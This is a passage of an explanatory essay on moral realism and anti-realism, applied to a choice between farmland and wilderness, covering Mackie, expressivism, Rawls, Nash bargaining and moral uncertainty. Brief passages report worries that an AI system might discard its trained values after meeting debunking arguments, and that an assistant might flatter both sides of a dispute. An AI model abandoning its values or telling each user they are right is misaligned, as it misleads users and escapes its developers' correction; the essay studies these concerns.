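Dale and Saad apply these arguments to artificial intelligence. Researchers often assume that a powerful AI system should act on human preferences, however they define those preferences. Dale and Saad find it "far from obvious" that this is the right goal, because some people are sadists and humanity has a poor moral record. Debunking arguments add to the doubt, because if our belief in human superiority came from tribal habits, a system that faithfully acted on our preferences could make a very large moral mistake.

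Other possible goals, such as following the true moral theory or whatever values a fair procedure would select, don't avoid the problem. Somebody has to decide whose preferences go into the procedure, and a debunking argument might show that people left out animals or digital minds for bad reasons. Telling the system to follow the true moral theory would answer the planet-first person only if the system could find that theory, and the system would have no better starting point than the judgments evolution helped to give us.

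Dale and Saad also worry that a capable system that encountered these arguments might decide its values were only the product of its training, or of its trainers' evolutionary history, and drop them. Trying to keep the system ignorant of the arguments would probably fail, since they are all over the internet. Dale and Saad think it is safer for a system to change its values too little than too much, because a mistaken change could be catastrophic, while a delay can usually be corrected.

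Dale and Saad tentatively propose a parliament of AI systems with different moral and philosophical outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. To test it, researchers could give its members fabricated evidence that the badness of early death is merely an evolved belief, then ask them to vote on killing a person in return for a slightly larger budget. The parliament would pass the test if even one member voted against the killing. A parliament that required unanimity and contained both a planet-first and a humans-first member would similarly block any attempt to impose H or P. Dale and Saad acknowledge that the design makes sense only where waiting does little harm. If a species died out or a child starved during a deadlock, the loss would be permanent.

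## How opponents of realism answer

Suppose the realists' replies fail, and there is no fact about whether P is better than H. Anti-realists disagree about a great deal, but none of their theories supports the inference that we should therefore do what people want. Many people make this inference because they think that if we can't discover what is right, we have only what people want to go on.

### From "no moral facts" to "do what people want"

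The inference has two lines:

1. There are no facts about which outcome is right.
2. So we ought to bring about the outcome that people prefer.

The second line is itself a contested moral claim, since it implies that the planet-first person should give up the rivers if enough people would rather have farmland. If the first line undermines "P is better than H", it equally undermines "the outcome people prefer is better". Someone could add the premise that preferences should decide wherever there are no moral facts, but that is also a claim about what should happen and needs the same support as the others.

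Explaining moral judgments is different from giving a rule for making them, but the two are easy to confuse, which makes the inference tempting. Russell thought that calling something good expresses a desire. The planet-first person's judgment may express a desire, but her desire is for a wild planet, not for satisfying as many desires as possible. Even if her judgment comes from her desires, that doesn't give her a reason to count everyone else's.

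A Swiss student staying with Hare read Albert Camus and announced that nothing mattered. Hare got him to agree that people say something matters to express concern about it. The student was concerned about many things, so he couldn't sincerely say that nothing mattered. *If Nothing Matters* (Kahane 2017) discusses a possibility that this argument ignores. Realists may be right that to matter is to matter objectively, and anti-realists may be right that nothing does. In that case nothing matters, and it is irrelevant that some things matter *to us*. A poll showing that most people prefer H would then be evidence of their attitudes but not of what to do.

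Hare had also argued that it makes no difference whether objective values exist, because people would care about the same things either way. In a reply included on the quotation page *J. L. Mackie*, Mackie accepted that people's concerns could be the same with or without objective values, but argued that something would validate some of those concerns only if such values existed.

An anti-realist can still believe that human preferences should determine the outcome, but this belief is then one of her own values, and she has to defend it to Graber like any other. The table shows how four anti-realist positions treat the dispute.

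| Position | What "P is better than H" means | Can it be mistaken? | When two people disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error theory (Mackie) | P has more objective value than H | It is always untrue | Both are wrong |
| Expressivism (Blackburn, Gibbard) | It expresses an attitude or plan that favors P | Yes, in the view of anyone whose attitudes oppose it | Their attitudes conflict |
| Relativism (Harman) | P ranks above H by a particular moral framework | Yes, if that framework implies otherwise | Both may be right, each by their own framework |
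| Constructivism (Street) | The speaker's own values, thought through, favor P | Yes, if she has the facts wrong or misjudges what her values imply | Both may be right, if they start from different values |

### Error theory and what to do next

Mackie, unlike expressivists, thought that people who make moral claims are trying to state facts. *Cognitivist Error Theory* (2019), a page of Pomona College course notes, contrasts him with Ayer, who thought that saying it is wrong to kill the innocent is in effect saying "boo!" to the killing.

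Besides the argument from disagreement, Mackie argued that objective values would be "queer". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Objectivity* (2011) divides this objection into a problem about what such values would be and one about how we could know them. If wild rivers had objective value, that fact would give everyone, whatever they cared about, a reason to protect them. Mackie thought nothing else in the world is like this, and that we would need a special faculty to detect it. Parfit could answer with his comparison to mathematics, and Railton could answer that moral facts need not give everyone a reason to act.

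If Mackie was right, error theorists have to decide what to do with moral talk, since it seems dishonest to go on making claims they think are untrue. Philosophers call this the "now what" question. The main answers are:

- *Abolish it.* Stop making moral claims and discuss only what people want and what would happen.
- *Treat it as fiction.* Keep talking as if some acts were wrong, without believing it. Richard Joyce suggested that this could help people resist temptation.
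- *Keep it.* Go on holding moral beliefs in daily life, and remember the error theory only when doing philosophy.
- *Replace its meaning.* Use the same words to express attitudes, or to report natural facts such as how much suffering an act causes.

Jaquet argues that every answer to the "now what" question except fictionalism is really a form of abolitionism. Kalf, in *Which answers to the now what question collapse into abolitionism (if any)?*, replies that replacing moral claims with claims about natural facts is not abolitionism. The dispute is partly about how far the meaning of "wrong" can change before people who use the word are no longer talking about morality.

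An error theorist can't say one of these answers is *morally* right, so she has to choose the one that best serves her aims. Someone who puts the planet first and gives up moral talk could still say she loves the rivers and describe what people would lose without them, but she could no longer say her opponent was morally wrong. If moral language helps her recruit allies, she has a practical reason to keep it.

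Mackie hoped to show that both everyday moral thinking and moral theory could succeed without objective values, according to Mizzoni in *Moral Realism, Objective Values And J.L. Mackie*. As the subtitle of Mackie's book suggests, he thought people have to invent right and wrong.

### Expressivism and value when nobody cares

Allan Gibbard and the British philosopher Simon Blackburn have developed the expressivist idea much further than Russell did. For Blackburn, judging that a forest is valuable for its own sake can just be valuing it that way. For Gibbard, it is accepting norms, or having plans, that call for valuing it that way. The planet-first person and the humans-first person disagree like two people planning a holiday together when one wants the mountains and the other wants the beach. They can't carry out both plans, even though neither is describing anything incorrectly.

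Expressivists deny that their view makes the value of human welfare or rivers depend on anyone caring about them. As Schwenkenbecher and Rubin explain, "Rivers would have no value if nobody cared about them" is itself a value judgment, and someone who accepts it values rivers only on the condition that people care about them. Most people who love rivers attach no such condition. They are dismayed now when they imagine a future in which nobody cares. A humans-first person can likewise say that starvation would be bad even if everyone became indifferent to it.

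Blackburn's project, which he calls *quasi-realism*, is to justify talking as realists do without assuming any moral facts at the start. Many expressivists will even say that it is a *fact* that human welfare matters, because they think calling it a fact adds nothing to saying that it matters. But realists start with moral facts and explain moral judgments as attempts to describe them, whereas expressivists such as Gibbard start with the state of mind of someone making a moral judgment.

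Expressivists can also admit that they might be mistaken. On Blackburn's account, a person who thinks "I may be wrong about P" is allowing that her view might change if she improved her outlook, for instance by learning more or becoming more sympathetic. The philosopher Andy Egan objected in 2007 that this makes each person a special case. I can call your deepest convictions mistaken even if they would survive every change you would consider an improvement, but if the same is true of mine, I can't make sense of the thought that they are mistaken. It would be odd if the planet-first person were immune to a kind of error that everyone else can make.

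### The embedding problem

The best-known objection to expressivism concerns sentences in which a moral claim is only a part. Suppose the planet-first person argues:

1. Damming the last wild river is wrong.
2. If damming the last wild river is wrong, then paying someone to dam it is wrong.
3. So paying someone to dam it is wrong.

On the simplest expressivist theory, line 1 expresses disapproval of damming the river. But a person can accept line 2 without disapproving of the dam. The words "damming the last wild river is wrong" therefore seem to mean different things in the two lines, so the argument seems to rely on an ambiguity. Woods, in *The Frege-Geach Problem*, compares this to inferring that Barclays is the shore of a body of water because it is a bank. The problem is named after the German logician Gottlob Frege and the British philosopher Peter Geach, who used it against Hare in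 1960.

Blackburn's first solution, in 1984, was that line 2 expresses disapproval of a combination of attitudes, namely disapproving of the dam without disapproving of paying for it. Someone who accepts lines 1 and 2 but rejects line 3 has the combination she disapproves of, so her attitudes conflict.

Mark van Roojen objected that this confuses inconsistency with something the person merely thinks is wrong. Suppose we replace line 2 with "it is wrong to disapprove of the dam and not disapprove of paying for it". On Blackburn's account, the new line expresses the same attitude as the old one, so the argument should still be valid. It clearly isn't, because a person's attitudes can be wrong without making line 3 follow. Blackburn later proposed that such sentences express commitments to accept certain patterns of attitudes.

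Gibbard's solution uses complete plans, which cover what to do and whom to blame in every situation. A moral claim rules out the plans that conflict with it. In the example, only two features of a plan are relevant:

| Plan | Blame for damming? | Blame for paying? | Ruled out by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Neither line |
| B | Yes | No | Line 2 |
| C | No | Yes | Line 1 |
| D | No | No | Line 1 |

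Only plan A is consistent with both lines, and plan A includes blame for paying, so line 3 follows. The sentence about the dam means the same thing in both places, because it always picks out plans A and B. Gibbard can handle mixed claims such as "damming the river is wrong but profitable" by pairing each plan with a description of the facts.

The American philosopher Mark Schroeder doubts that this explains enough. His objection, which develops one by Nicholas Unwin, starts from three different things we might say about a humans-first person:

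- She doesn't think that damming the river is wrong.
- She thinks that *not* damming the river is wrong.
- She thinks that damming the river is *not wrong*.

In the first case she lacks disapproval of damming, and in the second she disapproves of not damming. We can't describe the third in terms of disapproval. Blackburn adds another attitude, tolerance, which conflicts with disapproval. Schroeder asks why the two conflict. Two beliefs can conflict because of what they are about, as when someone believes both that the river is dry and that it isn't. Tolerance and disapproval of damming are about the same thing, so the conflict has to come from the attitudes themselves. He thinks expressivists have assumed that these attitudes conflict without explaining why.

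Woods thinks Schroeder has given expressivists something extra to explain but has not shown that they can't explain it. After all, the conflict between approving and disapproving of the same thing is familiar. He also warns that expressivist theories of meaning have "barely left their infancy" and that nobody has yet compared them in detail with linguists' usual theories. Expressivism's account of moral reasoning is therefore unfinished, which is a real weakness because people argue about morality so much.

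### Relativism and lost disagreement

Gilbert Harman, an American philosopher, thought that an act is right or wrong only relative to a moral framework, and that no framework is the true one. He compared morality to motion. A cup on a table in a moving train is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the track, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is really moving.

In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), Harman suggested that people's shared moralities come from tacit agreements reached through a kind of bargaining. This would explain why most people think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to help. Everyone gains from a ban on harm, but the rich and strong gain little from a strict duty to help, so the bargain includes only a weak one. If Harman was right, we should expect moralities to protect nature mainly to the extent that some of the people bargaining care about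 it, since tigers and rivers have nothing to bargain with.

The main objection to relativism is that it implies people don't disagree when they do. If one person says "I'm cold" and another says "I'm not", they don't disagree, because each is talking about a different person. On Harman's theory, Graber seems to be saying that P is better by one framework, and his opponent that it isn't better by another, so each could accept what the other says. In fact, each thinks the other is wrong, and they want incompatible outcomes for the same planet.

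A relativist can reply that two people may disagree in their attitudes even when everything they say is true. Harman later proposed that, besides making relative claims that can be true or false, relativists could use moral words to express their attitudes and oppose other people's. This restores the conflict between Graber and his opponent, but the solution comes from expressivism and faces the same embedding problem.

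Relativism also doesn't let human preferences settle which outcome is right. The most widely preferred outcome is best relative to the framework of someone who counts everyone's preferences equally, but it may not be best relative to Graber's. Harman recognized no further framework from which to say that Graber should switch.

### Constructivism and contingency

Constructivists agree that moral truth depends on a standpoint, but they disagree about how to define that standpoint. Many definitions of constructivism refer to a procedure, such as choosing principles behind a veil of ignorance. Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, finds these definitions inadequate and instead defines constructivism by the standpoint of someone who already values things. In her version, a value judgment is true for a person if it follows from that person's other values and the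 nonmoral facts.

A person can easily be wrong about which outcome is better by her own standards. Suppose somebody wants P because she can't bear to think of animals suffering, and then learns that most young animals in the restored wilderness would starve or be eaten. If preventing suffering is her deepest concern, P may not be the better outcome by her standards, however sure she felt. Another person who wants P because she loves wildness itself, and who already knew about the starvation, would not have made this mistake.

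Korsgaard is also a constructivist, but she thinks that anyone who values anything is committed to valuing humanity. As Walden explains, Street denies that merely valuing something commits people to any substantive moral conclusion, so the moral conclusions they are committed to depend on the particular values they start with.

This makes morality contingent. Gibbard imagined a perfectly coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer. Street accepts that this man has reason to torture people. Many philosophers consider that conclusion absurd enough to refute her theory. Her view also implies that the planet-first person might have had most reason to pursue H if her upbringing had been different.

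Constructivists reply that such a Caligula would have to be very unlike any human being we know, and that his reasons don't weaken our excellent reasons to stop him. They add that calling him irrational wouldn't protect his victims. Knowing that a value is contingent also need not make a person less committed to it, just as a mother doesn't love her child any less for knowing that she would have loved a different child if she had conceived a month later.

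The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure adds that our starting values come from history as well as evolution. People develop moralities together over time, so they share more than a theory about isolated individuals suggests. That makes Caligula a more remote worry, but it helps less with Graber, who reached a different ranking from his critics despite sharing their evolutionary past and much of their history.

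### Two opposite charges

Critics of anti-realism say that if there are no moral facts, anything goes. Parfit argued that in that case nothing would matter, and he directed this argument at Blackburn, Gibbard and Street, among others. Several of them respond in *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2016), a collection of essays on his view.

"Anything goes" means that everything is permitted, which is itself a moral claim. Error theorists think it is untrue, just like the claim that some things are forbidden. Expressivists think it expresses tolerance of everything, including torture, an attitude hardly anyone has. On Harman's view, it is false relative to nearly every moral framework, and on Street's, nearly everyone's values imply that it is false. A reviewer of Mackie and Harman explained in The New York Review of Books that Mackie rejected a view about the status of moral values, not the practice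 of morality.

A more careful critic might say that people who accept anti-realism *ought* to take their obligations less seriously, since they know those obligations come from upbringing and evolution. Blackburn answers that whether they ought to is another moral question. Someone could accept a norm of ignoring any duty with a contingent origin, but nothing forces her to accept it, and most people don't.

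An anti-realist can condemn Caligula, jail him and give her reasons, but critics are right that she can't say he has missed a fact that would count against him regardless of what anyone valued. If critics mean this by "anything goes", the anti-realist has to accept it and deny that it is as alarming as it sounds.

The opposite charge is that anti-realists have no reason not to impose their values. If no ranking has special standing, a planet-first person with an army might as well bring about P by force. But "I may impose my values" is also a moral claim, and it doesn't follow from the lack of a fact that forbids imposing them. Someone who values other people's freedom has a reason not to use the army, whether or not that value is objective.

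Some people make the same mistake in reverse and infer that we must tolerate all rankings because none is privileged. Williams called this "vulgar relativism". Its proponents hold that right and wrong are relative to a society, yet also that every society has a duty of tolerance. Anti-realism supports neither imposing values nor tolerating them, just as it supports neither H nor P.

Schwenkenbecher and Rubin think anti-realists have a better reason than realists to look for agreement. Gibbard holds that the main biological function of moral discussion is to coordinate what people do, and Rawls had a similar view of its social role. If so, someone who argues about morality without seeking consensus defeats the purpose of arguing. For a realist, the purpose is to find the truth, and dissent matters only if it suggests she is wrong.

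This argument has a gap, because not everyone who takes part in a practice has to share its function as their aim. A planet-first person may join a debate only to win it, and if she doesn't need her opponents' cooperation, the origins of moral talk won't make her compromise. Realists also have a reason to keep talking that anti-realists may lack. If there is one correct answer, people who disagree can't all be right, so a realist who disagrees with someone might be mistaken.

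### Whether environmentalists should want people to be realists

Many environmental philosophers have thought that their cause depends on moral realism. Karen Green describes the worry that environmental ethics has bleak prospects if it needs objective values of Moore's kind and Mackie's objections to such values succeed. Robert Elliot, who appealed to Routley's desire for mountain ash, replies in *Facts About Natural Values* (1996) that people can reject human-centered ethics and still think that value depends on valuers. He adds that if value does depend on valuers, our values and motives need not change.

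Schwenkenbecher and Rubin separate three things that people mean by "intrinsic value":

- *Non-instrumental value* is any value a thing has other than as a means to something else.
- *Moore's intrinsic value* depends only on what the thing is like in itself, apart from its relations to other things.
- *Objective value* doesn't depend on any valuer.

Something can have non-instrumental value without having value in Moore's sense, which depends only on what the thing is like in itself. A perfect copy of a Van Gogh is like the original in itself, but most people value the original more because of who painted it. Similarly, someone may value a forest for its history, because people have never interfered with it. Environmentalists often care about facts like that, so Moore's sense is too narrow for them. Schwenkenbecher and Rubin conclude that non-instrumental value is enough to support a duty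 to protect nature for its own sake. Expressivists and constructivists can both accept non-instrumental value, although constructivists may have to give up objective value. This would not satisfy Rolston, who is a realist about the tigers' value.

Other philosophers still see advantages in realism. *Environ-Moral Realism* argues that most environmental ethicists have assumed anti-realism for fear of deriving values from facts, and that naturalist realism would give them more options.

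Another argument for realism is practical, that people may try harder to do what they think is right if they believe it is objectively right. In a 2013 experiment, Liane Young and A. J. Durwin asked passersby to give money to a charity for poor children. Before asking for donations, they asked some people whether some things are just morally right or wrong "wherever you happen to be from in the world". They asked others whether culture and upbringing shape our morals, so that no moral question has an absolute right answer. A third group was asked neither question. Those asked the first question were twice as likely to donate as those in the other two groups, which did not differ from each other.

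Schwenkenbecher and Rubin point out that many anti-realists could say yes to the first question. An expressivist who opposes hitting children, whatever the local custom, would agree that it is wrong wherever you are from. The experiment therefore compared belief in universal standards with relativism, and did not show whether realism has any effect of its own. Giving to charity may also be a poor guide to how people treat duties such as cutting emissions. If realism did make people more determined, it would do so for people who think environmental regulations are unjust as much as for those who want more of them.

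*Mandatory non-anthropocentrism* (2013) adds that professional ethicists, many of whom presumably believe in moral facts, don't behave better than other people. It concludes that environmental ethicists shouldn't insist that people must believe in nature's intrinsic value before they can treat nature well.

Realism may also have a drawback. The psychologists Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley asked people to what extent they thought various moral statements had a correct answer, and whether someone who disagreed with them must be mistaken. The more objective people considered a belief, the less comfortable they were with a person who disagreed, the more immoral they thought that person was, and the less they expected ever to change their own minds. This is only a correlation, and people may call a belief objective because they hold it strongly.

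Schwenkenbecher and Rubin use these results to argue that environmentalists may do better if people are anti-realists, because the public has to revise its ideas about harm and responsibility and then agree on what to do. This argument is reasonable for someone who wants a workable compromise such as M, but a planet-first person who wants P might prefer followers who never change their minds.

### What ordinary people think about moral objectivity

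Both sides of that debate need to know whether the public is realist. In their first study, published in 2008, Goodwin and Darley found that people treated moral statements as more objective than matters of taste or social convention, and almost as objective as scientific facts. But the answers varied by topic, and people were much more likely to think there was a correct answer about robbery than about abortion.

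The answers also depend on who is disagreeing. In 2011, Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues asked students about two individuals who judged the same act differently. The students mostly thought one had to be wrong if both came from the students' own culture. They were less sure if one belonged to an isolated warrior society, and even less sure if one was an extraterrestrial whose main interest was increasing the number of pentagons in the universe. Perhaps people treat morality as objective only among those who share enough of their outlook. If so, it would be useful to ask them whether Graber seems more like a fellow student or the extraterrestrial.

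The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that many of these studies measure belief in universal standards rather than belief in standards independent of anyone's views. It doubts that ordinary people have a definite opinion on such a fine distinction, and mentions some habits that point away from realism. For example, people seem unwilling to defer to experts on moral questions, although they readily defer to them on medical ones.

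In a 2020 study, Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Cole Wright tried to avoid these problems with new questions designed to separate the possible views more clearly. Most participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. Many thought the truth of a moral claim depends on both their own beliefs and their culture's.

These findings matter for Mackie's theory, though they can't show whether there are moral facts. If many people never meant to assert that anything has objective value, they haven't made the error he describes, and some form of relativism or expressivism would fit what they say better.

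## Choosing fairly without agreement on the right outcome

Two sisters who each want their grandmother's house can agree to let a judge decide, though each still thinks she should get it. People who disagree about H, M and P could likewise agree on how to decide without agreeing on what is best.

Realists and anti-realists can both accept this. A realist may believe that P is the better outcome, and also that nobody should force it on people who have reasonable doubts. An anti-realist may simply want to live with her neighbors on terms they accept. Both can keep their views on premise 2 and need only reject step 6, the claim that nothing privileges one way of choosing among conflicting preferences.

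### Agreement for different reasons

Rawls spent much of his later career studying lasting disagreement. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, in *Political Liberalism* (1993) he treats a "reasonable pluralism" of religious and philosophical outlooks as effectively permanent. He asks how a society can use force legitimately when its members will never share one outlook.

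His answer depends on what he called an *overlapping consensus*. *Justice As Fairness*, his 1985 essay, describes this as one that includes all the opposing doctrines likely to last and win followers in a more or less just democracy. People support the same principles, each for reasons drawn from her own outlook. A believer may defend freedom of worship because she thinks God doesn't value forced faith, and an atheist because she doesn't want religious leaders running her life.

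A planet-first person and a humans-first person might both support a rule that requires a public hearing for the people who would lose most before anyone dams a river or closes a forest to its users. The humans-first person likes the rule because it protects villagers, and the planet-first person because it slows construction.

Rawls (1987), in *On the Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, a settlement that rests only on self-interest or group interest. He thought such a settlement could not be stable, because it depends on "a fortuitous conjunction of contingencies". If the planet-first person keeps to the hearing rule only because she lacks the votes to close the forest, she will drop it when she gets them. She has a reason to keep it even then if she thinks it is fair.

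Rawls drew his principles from ideas already present in democratic institutions, so he was addressing people who share those traditions, and not all of humanity does. Principles that people can share also tend to leave many questions open, as the hearing rule does by being compatible with H, M and P. That may be acceptable in a theory of legitimate government, but it is less helpful to someone who has to choose among whole outcomes.

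### Who stands behind the veil of ignorance

Rawls used a thought experiment to work out which principles are fair. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes it, free and equal people jointly choose principles for their society from behind a *veil of ignorance*, which hides their personal characteristics and their views about what is worth pursuing in life. Someone who doesn't know whether she is rich can't choose principles that favor the rich.

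The veil would also hide whether she puts the planet or people first. She would know that she is a human being who has to eat, so she would worry about turning out to be a hungry villager in P. She might also turn out to love wild rivers, just as she might turn out to be devout, so she has some reason to keep some rivers wild. This points toward something like M. But this reasoning protects the rivers only because somebody might want them. A planet-first person thinks they matter whether or not anybody wants them, and the veil removes that view before the discussion starts.

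Some philosophers have tried to extend the original position beyond human beings. Donald VanDeVeer argued in 1979 that if neutrality requires hiding the parties' race and sex from them, it also requires hiding their species, so that they know only that they have interests. According to *论人对动物的正义义务*, a Chinese article on duties of justice to animals, VanDeVeer expected such parties to protect whoever is worst off, including creatures that can feel but have no sense of justice. In *Why Not Noah's Ark?*, the British political theorist Brian Barry also saw no reason in principle why the original position could not protect animals' interests.

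Magaña (2022), in *¿Caben los animales en la filosofía política de John Rawls?*, argues that the main attempts to include animals in Rawls's theory end up contradicting important parts of it. One difficulty is that Rawls's parties choose terms they will then have to keep, and a tiger can't keep an agreement to leave a villager's goats alone.

Even if the extension works, it may not favor P. A cautious chooser who could turn out to be any sentient creature might prefer a world with fewer wild animals, since so many die soon after birth. Hiding species membership would also make the chooser take tigers into account but not rivers, since nobody could turn out to be a river.

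Myšička, in *Environmentální spravedlnost a rawlsiánská teorie společenské smlouvy*, holds that contract theory in Rawls's tradition can still help with environmental justice and that nature has value beyond its usefulness to people. One way to combine these claims would be to appoint someone to speak for nature. New Zealand did this in 2017, when it made the Whanganui River a legal person with two guardians, one nominated by the Crown and one by the river's Māori tribes. A guardian can represent the river at hearings, but people still have to decide how much its interests count against those of the farmers along its banks, and those who put the planet first will answer differently from those who put humans first.

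### Fair principles for AI systems

Rawls wrote about states. In 2020, the philosopher Iason Gabriel applied the same approach to artificial intelligence, where somebody has to choose the principles that powerful systems will follow. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. No moral theory we know of is likely to capture the whole truth.
2. Even if somebody found the true theory, she could not convince everyone by evidence and reason alone, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about value.
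3. So building AI systems around one theory would impose it on people who reject it, and with a powerful technology this could become a form of domination.
4. We should therefore look for principles that people can accept as fair while they go on disagreeing about morality.

Gabriel did not think we could avoid the problem by having a system learn values from human behavior. Somebody would have to choose whose behavior it learned from, and the people it learned from might be wrong.

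He suggested three sources of fair principles: an overlapping consensus, perhaps on human rights; a choice behind the veil of ignorance; and voting or democratic discussion. He noted that rights against violence have wide support but give little positive guidance, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. Agreement can also be shallow. Researchers who compared 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but differed on what the principles meant. Few of the guidelines came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America.

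A consensus on human rights would rule out spreading Graber's virus, but it would not settle how much farmland to return to the wild. Gabriel allowed that agreed principles could include the intrinsic value of nature, which a measure of human interests would leave out. Presumably, the principles would include it only if enough people wanted that. He also warned against tying AI systems too closely to present morality, since past societies accepted serious injustices.

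Gabriel and others have since developed the proposal. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which he wrote with many colleagues, holds that the best principles are likely to come from fair social deliberation and to have people's active endorsement. *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), which he wrote with Geoff Keeling, criticizes two popular alternatives: making AI systems follow human intentions, and making them helpful, honest and harmless. It argues that neither gives enough guidance to systems that deal with many parties. According to the University of Oxford's summary of a talk on this work, neither takes seriously the need to justify a system's conduct to the people it affects.

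*Beyond Preferences* (2026) assesses the written principles that developers give AI models using Rawls's idea that a justifiable constitution must be acceptable to everyone under its authority. But accepting a principle doesn't settle how to apply it. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) points to evidence that in a substantial share of the comparisons people make when labeling AI responses, the stated principles conflict or favor neither response. Two people who both endorse "avoid serious harm" may also disagree about whether drowning an uninhabited valley is a harm.

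A system can also create an appearance of agreement. An assistant that told both Graber and his opponent that they were right would please them both without settling their disagreement. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that real conflicts of value should stay visible, and that an assistant should not hide them by agreeing with whoever is talking to it. *Justice After Identity* (2026) calls a similar danger "alignment-induced consensus".

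### What a bargain would give

People who can't agree on principles may still be able to strike a deal. In 1950, the American mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for predicting or recommending a deal between two parties. Let u₁ and u₂ be the parties' utilities from a deal, and d₁ and d₂ what they would get if the talks failed. The *Nash solution* is the outcome, or lottery among outcomes, that gives both parties at least what they would get without a deal and maximizes the product of their gains:

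(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions. It never chooses a deal when another would be better for both parties. It treats the parties alike when their positions are alike. Its choice stays the same if we remove unchosen options, or if we measure either party's utility on a different scale. This last condition avoids the problem with weighted sums. If we multiply the planet-first party's utilities by 20, every product becomes 20 times as large, so the same deal wins.

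Suppose a humans-first party has utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 for H, M and P, and a planet-first party has 0, 0.5 and 1, as in the weighted sums. Suppose also that both get 0 if the talks fail, perhaps because they would fight and ruin both the farms and the forests. H and P each give a product of 0, since one party gains nothing. Tossing a coin between H and P gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. M gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and no lottery gives a higher product, so the solution is M.

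Now suppose the humans-first party holds most of the land and would get 0.7 without a deal. It will refuse M, which is worth only 0.6 to it. A lottery that gives H with probability p, and M otherwise, is worth 0.6 + 0.4p to the humans-first party and 0.5(1 − p) to the planet-first party. The product of their gains is (0.4p − 0.1) × 0.5(1 − p), which is largest when p is 0.625. The table also includes the reverse case, in which the planet-first party is the strong one.

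| Utilities if talks fail (humans-first, planet-first) | Nash solution | Humans-first party gets | Planet-first party gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | M | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 and 0 | 62.5% H, 37.5% M | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| 0 and 0.7 | 30% M, 70% P | 0.18 | 0.85 |

Each party has the same preferences among the outcomes, with the same strength, in every row. Only their ability to do without a deal changes, so the bargain reflects power as well as values.

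The solution also depends on who counts as a party. Suppose nine humans-first people and one planet-first person, with these same utilities, each bargain for themselves, and everyone gets 0 if the talks fail. The product of their ten gains is highest with a lottery of 75% H and 25% M. If the same people bargain as two camps, the solution is M.

A lottery can be a fair way to choose the future of a planet. The AI & Humanity Lab's *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* defends a role for randomness in automated decisions, using John Broome's idea that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. By that standard, H should get a 62.5% chance only if the claims in its favor are strong enough. But in the second row of the table, H gets that chance because the humans-first party holds the land. Rawls would call the result a modus vivendi, and the planet-first party would have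 reason to reopen the talks if it acquired land of its own.

### Trade between value systems, and threats

Real parties have more to bargain over than three outcomes. Moorhouse and MacAskill put their hopes in *moral trade*, in which people with different values make exchanges that improve the world by each side's standards. In an example from the Forethought essay, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better for it.

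Trade works best when people want different things. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill imagines a far future with environmentalists, who want to preserve natural ecosystems, and utilitarians, who want to spread joy as widely as possible. If the environmentalists kept the Earth and the utilitarians settled distant galaxies, both groups would get most of what they want. He and Moorhouse expect that advanced AI could make such deals easier by finding good trades and enforcing contracts.

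This would remove much of the conflict between H and P, but only for people who have other planets to live on. On a single planet, the parties need what Moorhouse and MacAskill call a hybrid good, a use of the same resources that serves both sets of values. M is a modest example, because it is worth 0.6 to one party and 0.5 to the other, while a coin toss between H and P is worth 0.5 to each.

Similar values can make trade harder. Two people who think worship matters most, but worship different gods, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Trade is also less promising when both sides want the same resource and value every additional unit as much as the last. This is roughly the situation when one group wants as much land as possible for wilderness and another wants as much as possible for farms.

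Threats are a more serious weakness. Alice doesn't care about animals, but she knows that Bob does, so she threatens to mistreat many of them unless he hands over his resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob may think the world would have been better without her.

The bargain over H, M and P shows why threats are tempting. Suppose the humans-first party would get a utility of 0.7 without a deal, and the planet-first party credibly threatens to wreck the farms if the talks fail, reducing that to 0. The threat moves the solution from the lottery to M and raises the planet-first party's utility from 0.19 to 0.5, although that party has offered nothing. If the humans-first party refuses to give in and the planet-first party carries out the threat, both get 0.

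Moorhouse and MacAskill think threats could cancel much of the benefit of trade, especially if bad things matter more than good ones, because even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could do great harm. People who object to making threats on principle could also lose most of what they have to people who don't. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that they haven't studied the problem in depth. They still consider partial agreement combined with trade the most likely route to a very good future, provided power doesn't end up in a few hands and majorities don't ban what minorities value most.

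### When one person is unsure who is right

An official who has to decide about Chitwan may agree with neither side. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord start from the fact that we often don't know how to weigh the interests of animals against those of humans, "but we still need to act".

Suppose the official is 80% confident in the humans-first view and 20% confident in the planet-first view. Under one rule, known as My Favorite Theory, she follows the view she finds most probable, so she chooses H. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* objects that this can be reckless. If there is a 49% chance that some animals have moral standing, a very slight benefit to one human is a poor reason to do them massive harm.

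The main alternative is to maximize *expected choiceworthiness*. The official scores how strongly each view favors each option, multiplies each score by her confidence in that view, and adds up the results for each option. If she uses the two parties' utilities as scores, H gets 0.8, M gets 0.58 and P gets 0.2, so she still chooses H. But this assumes the two views' scores are on the same scale. If four times as much is at stake on the planet-first view, M wins with 0.88. If ten times as much is at stake, P wins with 2.

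This resembles the problem of comparing two people's utilities, except that one person is considering both views. If the official is unsure whether only welfare matters or whether beauty matters too, she can assume that a unit of welfare, which both views value, is worth the same on each, and use it to set the scale. This is harder when she is comparing a utilitarian view with a Kantian one, which sorts acts into permissible and impermissible and may not use degrees at all.

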